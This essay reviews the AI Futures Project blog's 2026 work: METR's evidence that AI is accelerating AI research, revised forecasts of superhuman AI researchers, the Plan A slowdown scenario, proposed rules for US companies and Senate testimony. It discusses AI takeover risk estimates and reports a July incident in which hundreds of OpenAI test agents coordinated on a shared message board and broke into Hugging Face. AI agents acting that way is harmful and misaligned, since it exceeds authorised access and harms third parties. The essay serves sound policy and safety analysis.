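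METR has some independence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Evidence of fast progress might please investors, but it also brought the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

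### "After all"

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on the blog within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace, and 80% of that increase is 0.72, which gives about the same result. The team calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February, AI's contribution had been one of the scenario's weakest predictions.

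*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the report or see the redacted evidence. Progress depends partly on training with more computing power, which AI hadn't sped up, so doubling the overall pace requires better algorithms to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on trend, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra settled on about ten times. Anthropic staff had reported about twelve times in informal polls.

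The AI Futures Model had not expected this. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. The model had put full coding automation later than its predecessor mainly because it assumed little speed-up at this stage, and METR's report was evidence against that assumption. The team looked for the reason the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion. In the meantime it tried several other ways of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher:

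| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software progress alone can feed an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
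| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date is particularly doubtful because filtering discards nearly all of the model's runs and keeps a few unusually fast ones. That only makes sense if the model is basically sound and the world is on one of its faster paths. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later because the requirement excluded many of the fastest runs.

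Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's SAR forecast was at least a year earlier than it had been in August. Lifland's moved further, since in August he hadn't expected even an Automated Coder, which comes before SAR in the model, until January 2030. They said METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. They also warned that the post might contain errors because they had written it quickly, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

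### Is the update too large?

If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right, and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3, which would have been much less surprising. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI.) Mowshowitz himself wasn't surprised by the higher figure. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier. He accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in spring 2026 and no lasting acceleration, but says the unreleased models rule this out.

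Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later raised the most detailed objections to them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. Using Greenblatt's model, he calculates that doubling the growth of computing power for experiments would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. He also thinks it would be odd if Anthropic hadn't increased it, because researchers who work faster can make use of more experiments. This is plausible. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called its guess of 80% substantially uncertain, and the reasons behind the guess are redacted.

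Tadepalli also doubts that researchers are working anywhere near seven to twelve times as fast. By his calculation, a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, than give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times for researchers and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI is a different company and its question measured the gain over an older model rather than over no AI, but the result is still a good reason not to take the Anthropic polls literally.

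His objection to the TED-AI forecast doesn't depend on any of these numbers. METR studied AI research, and many people with long timelines already accept that AI may automate it. They doubt that an excellent AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything else, since other fields may need data that is slow to collect. METR's report gives no evidence about this step, so it supports the 2027 forecast for SAR much better than the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI.

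Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. The explosion depends on whether AI's improvements to itself keep accelerating when computing power is fixed. The blog assumes they do when it uses his simple model.

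Google DeepMind's recent progress also fits poorly with the faster forecasts. Tadepalli had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead because they had better internal models to use in their research, but DeepMind's newest Gemini models have largely closed the gap in publicly released models. He acknowledges that DeepMind may still be behind internally.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction as the blog. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. On 20 November METR published more evidence, this time on public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to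 measure, so it will be harder to tell which of these forecasts is on track.

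## Policy proposals, readers and influence

AI 2027 made no recommendations, and some critics complained that it offered no practical solutions. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, published in December 2025, Marsh told hostile readers to wait a couple of months for the team's "positive vision for AGI", which he said would be easier to attack than his own modest suggestions. That vision came seven months later, on 9 July 2026, when the team announced its second scenario in *AI 2040* and described it as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

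### Plan A

In the new scenario, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the next government makes a deal with China in 2029. The two countries tell each other where their AI chips are, open their data centres to auditors and make all AI research public. Regulators ban the most dangerous kinds of research. Companies stop building more capable models until both governments are confident that nobody can steal them, then resume in January 2030. Researchers work cautiously on alignment for the next decade, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

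Even during this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans would do paid work, and the government would pay everyone a growing "Citizen's Dividend". The team considered a complete halt but thought an agreement to halt would be unstable. Nate Soares of MIRI, who favours a halt, doubts that Plan A would work as written. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as hoping that an attempt would at least produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

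Many critics don't believe that superintelligence is coming soon. Mowshowitz, who takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, replies that they should oppose Plan A and say so. Objections from people who accept more of the team's premises are harder to answer.

Tom Davidson's objection is probably the strongest. Larsen (2026) summarises it in *Plan A*, a post about further research, as a problem of "dry tinder". Under the deal, the world keeps building chips but can't use most of them to speed up AI research. If the deal collapsed, companies or governments could switch all those chips to research at once. That might cause a very fast intelligence explosion, in which case the slowdown would have increased the eventual danger.

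The team had foreseen this problem and proposed "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side puts data centres where the other can destroy them, in countries such as Canada and Mongolia, so that both would lose their chips if either broke the deal. But a critic on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, objected in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes before the destruction starts, and asked whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The team replied that it would gladly accept a better design, and that even its loose arrangement would improve on the status quo.

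Larsen also suggested a version of Plan A that limits the number of chips instead, which he thought would be easier to enforce. This answers Davidson more directly, since there would be fewer chips to redirect. It would probably also reduce the economic growth that is supposed to make the deal attractive.

Séb Krier, who once worked for the UK government, worries more about state power. Under Plan A, governments would monitor data-centre traffic and could shut down 90% of the computing power used for training. Krier thought the team had barely considered how a government might abuse these powers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or cut off its revenue with export controls. The team argues that publishing the research would spread power by letting everyone see what only the government can see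 now.

That is a reasonable answer about secrecy, but it doesn't show that a permanent inspection system is as safe as emergency powers that a president rarely uses. Krier also doubted that China would agree. The team expects China to agree because it is losing the race, but this reasoning holds only if Chinese leaders come to share the team's view of where AI is heading.

### Rules for American companies

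In AI 2040, the international deal comes before serious regulation at home. By August the team thought it might be better to start at home. The week before, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August, contains four tentative proposals that the government could impose on its own:

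| Proposal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
| Shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Slows AI most at the early stages, when the danger is lower |
| Older models for research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
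| Ceiling on risk | Each company may run an existential risk of up to 1% a month | Depends on the judgement of the assessors |

If the danger were close, the team would begin with the pause and work towards the risk ceiling, choosing either the shares or the older models as the step in between. Auditors with wide access to the companies would enforce these measures.

Regulators would require companies to publish the code and results from the 25% share, with limited exceptions. They wouldn't try to separate safety research from research that makes AI more capable, because much of it does both and they can't easily tell the difference. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. The team would start at about 5% and adjust the rules before raising the figure, since researchers might avoid using a company's best methods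 in work they had to publish.

The 1% ceiling is very high. The team compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic aircraft failures, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. The team arrived at 1% by assuming that an unrestricted takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Three companies that each run an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months would have a combined risk of about 42%, close to the 40% figure. But regulation is meant to lengthen takeoff. If takeoff lasted 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a risk of about 60%, and the monthly limit would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. The team offered its numbers only as an illustration, and said the monthly maximum would in practice be set higher because the early stages of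 takeoff might carry less risk than later ones.

By the team's estimates, the US could slow down for a while without China catching up, and speed up again if China got close. The team put the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimated that China would need around a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. The team also argued that American companies can't yet protect their models from a foreign government, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. These are good arguments for a short slowdown, but not for a long one that China doesn't join, and the team accepts that rules at home could gain "at most a year or so".

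### The Senate and the November appeal

On 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee at a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. The immediate cause was an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

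In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) asked for much more transparency, complaining that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. He also asked for companies to use less of their computing power for AI research and development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half for this, and suggested 10% as an example. The August proposal reaches about the same figure, since it leaves 5% for making AI more capable and the team assumes that safety research would contribute the equivalent of another 5%.

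Larsen's best guess in July was that a tenfold cut in computing power for research would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, Kokotajlo's fivefold cut would stretch a one-year takeoff to about three and a half years. The cut would apply worldwide only if other countries adopted it too.

In August, some team members thought that aggressively slowing AI down right away was clearly a good idea, while others thought it was neutral or only slightly good. All agreed it would be right once an Automated Coder was close. The November forecast largely resolved this disagreement. Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies weren't on track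 to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one.

The new forecast also undermines Plan A's timetable. If AIs surpass the best human researchers in 2027, a deal that waits for the 2028 election will come too late. This is a good reason to start with the companies, but the team has not yet published a scenario as detailed as Plan A for a pause that begins now.

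### Readers

The blog had over 29,000 subscribers in November 2026. It had published only 12 posts that year by 10 November, so most subscribers presumably didn't sign up for frequent news. The subscriber count doesn't show how many people open the emails or whether any of them make decisions about AI, and it leaves out people who read the posts elsewhere.

Readers respond most to forecasts and big announcements. The November update had 209 likes within about a day, already more than any other post since the end of December 2025. AI 2040 had 200 by October and the AI Futures Model 188. The June forecast of Chinese chipmaking, with 37 likes, and a January invitation to predict the year's AI progress, with 32 likes and one comment, had the fewest. The detailed rules for American companies drew 90 likes. Veld's guest post on competing AIs had only 87 likes but 44 comments, more than the Senate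 testimony. These numbers are tiny next to 29,000, and likes measure approval only among people who click.

A few larger outlets share or discuss the posts. Alexander linked to the early posts from Astral Codex Ten and later wrote *Introducing Plan A* there, calling the scenario "a wish list, a positive vision". LessWrong hosts critiques and the team's replies. Mowshowitz covered Plan A and the November forecast in his newsletter, and Forethought published Davidson's critique.

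Much of this circulation is among people who know each other. Alexander worked on Plan A, and Richard Ngo, a prominent critic of its optimism, had helped improve the drafts. A lively debate about a post is therefore weak evidence that it has reached anyone new. Some of them are still critical of the team's work. Ngo complained that readers couldn't easily tell which parts of the scenario were goals and which were there for realism, and Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, lower than the team did.

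### What the press took from the blog

AI 2027 itself reached a far wider public, with millions of readers, reportedly including Vice President JD Vance. Its authors also gave many interviews in 2025. Most of this audience had no need to visit the blog, so we can't infer the blog's readership from these facts.

When journalists do report the team's newer work, they tend to shorten it. Semafor described Plan A as a call for the US and China to cooperate on a "temporary pause" of frontier research. That describes the plan's first stage but leaves out the decade of slower, supervised progress that follows. In Axios, Ashley Gold summed up the advice as "slow everything down", which Mowshowitz thought technically right but easy to misread. Gold's article also included Kokotajlo's remark that it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

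The reports in early 2026 that the team had delayed its forecast were wrong in a more basic way, because they mistook a change of model for a change in the team's views. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, wrote that the articles "make substantial errors in their reporting". The team was partly responsible, because its online model opened with the settings of Lifland, who expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did. The team later changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings. The correction drew 65 likes, about a third as many as the post announcing the model.

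In November the risk was instead that readers would take the forecast as more certain than it was. Nine days after the blog's update, Nextgov/FCW, a news site for US government technology staff, ran a story headlined "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year" (Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*). The word "may" fairly reflects the blog's forecast. "Superintelligent" is less accurate, because the team's 35–65% estimate was for TED-AI, which is better than top experts at virtually all tasks but not necessarily far better, and its more confident forecast covered only AI research. The blog's own headline was more definite than the news story's, since its full title included the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" and gave no probability.

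### Evidence of influence

The Senate hearing is the clearest case of officials seeking out the team's views. In Liu's account, Kokotajlo's warning about companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs" led to a debate over whether stricter safeguards would let China get ahead. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China wouldn't pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which controls the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

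The legislation under discussion mostly addressed issues other than those Kokotajlo raised. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, planned a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He had announced it the day before the hearing, so Kokotajlo's testimony can't have prompted it. An earlier bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. That bill is closer to Kokotajlo's request for transparency, but it also predated the hearing. Neither bill, as Roll Call describes it, would limit the computing power that companies use for research. The White House was relying on a voluntary safety commitment that AI executives had just signed.

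The blog's effect on other people's forecasts is hard to separate from METR's. Croxton reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz describes many people revising their timelines in November, but he attributes those revisions to METR's report and treats the blog's update as one prominent reaction to it.

People at AI companies have noticed the proposals. Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised Plan A's emphasis on transparency and on spreading access to AI, though he didn't agree with all of it. Kokotajlo told the Senate that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted the need to "pace the frontier", a phrase from the employees' letter that the blog was answering, but that none had meaningfully done so. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, inspired the blog's proposal to reserve computing power for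 published safety research.
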